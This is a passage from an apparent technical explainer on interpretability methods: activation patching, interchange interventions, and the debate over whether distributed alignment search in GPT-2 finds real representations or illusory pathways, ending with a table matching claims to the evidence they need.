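The target prompt still contains its own request, which components outside the patch can read. Quirke demonstrated this problem with a function vector, an activation averaged over worked examples of a task. Adding the vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task, adding the vector succeeded 0% of the time. The vector evidently encoded the task, but its effect was too weak to override an instruction.

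A second check used three small transformers trained to add and subtract. In one, an intervention on the residual stream changed the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two had learned both operations perfectly but had not formed a compact state to transfer. The successful intervention shows that such an override is possible, but not that the method would detect one carried by attention heads in a large model.

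A strong heuristic can also hide a transfer. With the toy model's modulator removed, copying the computation into an agreement prompt lowers the margin from 4 to 2, so the answer stays the same even though the computation has transferred completely. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this, so researchers should report the margins too. That strict criterion doesn't explain the negative results in the table, though, because none of those heads had a specific effect on the scores either.

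The meaning of some information also depends on the prompt it is in. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit mostly encode whether the repeated name came first or second, rather than the name itself. Copying that signal between prompts with the repeated name in the same position should therefore have little effect, even if all the names are different. A researcher who expected the name from the source prompt to appear in the output would wrongly conclude that the heads carry nothing relevant.

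The heads in the table are therefore unlikely to carry a portable operation, but the study doesn't establish that they are modulators. It used only 25 problems per family and didn't report full confidence intervals for the head transfers. Showing that the heads are modulators would require positive evidence, such as an effect that disappears when the heuristic does.

### Interchange interventions

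A transfer test is more precise when the researcher specifies an algorithm and predicts the result of each swap, as *Causal Abstraction* requires. Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. The network runs on one input, called the base, and the new value comes from another, called the source.

The example uses two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the results.

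| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with the first check taken from the source | False | False | True |

The original answer is "false" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. A component that carried only the source's final answer, or a modulator with a constant state, would leave the output at "false". Correct predictions across many swaps like this are strong evidence that the component carries the result of the first check.

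Geiger and colleagues built a small neural network by hand to follow this algorithm and verified that it gave the predicted results. Each of the four places can hold one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of a base and a source input.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A high score can be misleading if most swaps shouldn't change the answer. If the shapes are random, a pair matches one-third of the time, so the first check has the same result in the base and the source with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. A component with no effect would score 56%. Counting only the swaps that should change the answer reduces its score to zero.

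An interchange intervention requires an algorithm with well-defined intermediate results and a guess about where the network stores them, but not a list of heuristics. Meeting these requirements is straightforward for pairs of shapes and much harder for a task like judging film reviews. Passing the test shows only that the network behaves like the algorithm on the swaps tested.

### When a patch creates the pathway it seems to find

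Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons. To find it, researchers can search for a direction in a component's activations (a weighted combination of its neurons) and swap only the value along that direction. Distributed alignment search does this by adjusting the direction until the swaps have the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example has three hidden units. Given an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

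y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. The table shows the effect of patching values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
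| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction combining the first two units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect, but patching their combined direction works as well as patching the third unit. The difference in the first unit causes the patch to change the second unit, which then has an effect it never has in normal operation.

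Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that represents which name came first, both in the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later.

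The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin between the right name and the repeated one. Values above 100% mean the model scored the repeated name higher on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later components" means the name mover heads. The three patches there have similar effects, as expected if the model uses the direction. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model.

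The search used one set of sentences and the test used others, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The patch's success therefore can't show that the MLP had learned to represent the names' positions.

They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a fact when patched, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP again had little effect. They suggest this explains why an editing method can change a fact through a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

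### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who also worked on *Causal Abstraction*, object to calling these results illusions. They note that real inputs vary along many directions that later layers ignore, and they see no reason for a genuine representation to avoid those directions.

They argue that the check for an illusion would reject even the third unit in the example above. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

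That figure depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define their check as a patch along the subspace that the remainder spans, which requires rescaling the remainder to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss of effect even larger, but in this network it gives an output of 5, with no loss. The check still can't distinguish the two directions here, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. This happens because the output depends on only one combination of the units, and both directions reduce to that combination. An MLP that writes 768 numbers doesn't have this problem, so the objection is weaker for GPT-2.

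Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. But a 46.7% reduction in the margin is substantial for one layer, even if the answer stays the same. The average margin in this experiment was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and the reduction would lower those odds to about 6.5 to 1. A similar percentage reduction would matter much less if the margin were small. For example, the margin between two names halves if the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, but the model's behaviour barely changes.

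Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. The experiment searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have found only a way to output one particular answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The two groups disagree about what to call the MLP direction, but neither thinks it shows that the MLP computes name order in the intact model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, though they think this is unlikely. They also acknowledge that they treat components such as MLPs as meaningful units. If researchers could freely redraw the boundaries between components, the difference between a real direction and a dormant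 one would be much less clear.

The reply also gives evidence that a transfer test on individual heads can miss information that their layer carries. For name order, each head in layer 8 had an interchange accuracy of about 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%, but the combined output of all the layer's attention heads scored about 48%.

### What each claim needs

These tests support claims of different strength. A researcher studying a component C can work down the table and stop at the last claim the evidence supports. Each claim also requires the evidence in the rows above it, except for the row on regulating a heuristic, which is an alternative to the claims below it.

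| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| C affects the score | Removing C changes the score on inputs that the researcher did not use to select it |
| C matters especially for this task | The damage exceeds that from random components in the same layers, and C matters less for other tasks the model can do |
| The model uses the way C varies between inputs | The damage remains when C's mean, or its output on a closely matched input, replaces its output |
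| C regulates a particular heuristic | Removing C changes agreement and conflict margins in opposite directions, but has no effect on neutral inputs or after removal of the heuristic |
| C carries information that determines the answer | Copying C between prompts changes the answer as its content predicts, and by more than matched controls do |
| C represents a particular step of an algorithm | Interchange interventions give the predicted answers on new inputs, including answers that neither original prompt would give |
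| C computes the answer | C's state is the answer, it responds as predicted to changes in what C reads, and the answer is not already present there |

The third row need not apply to a constant modulator, since only zero ablation reveals its effect. If the evidence for a later row comes from a direction found by search, the researcher should also patch the whole component and repeat the search with random weights.

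The test in the last row distinguishes computing an answer from relaying it. A component that only relays the answer can pass every swap test, since its state also determines the output. To find where information first appears, researchers can measure it before and after each component. Wu and colleagues did this for name order, an intermediate result in the indirect-object task. Interchange accuracy was about 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% in the stream after the layer. The heads in layer 8 therefore seem to supply most of this information, but some of it was already in the stream entering the layer.
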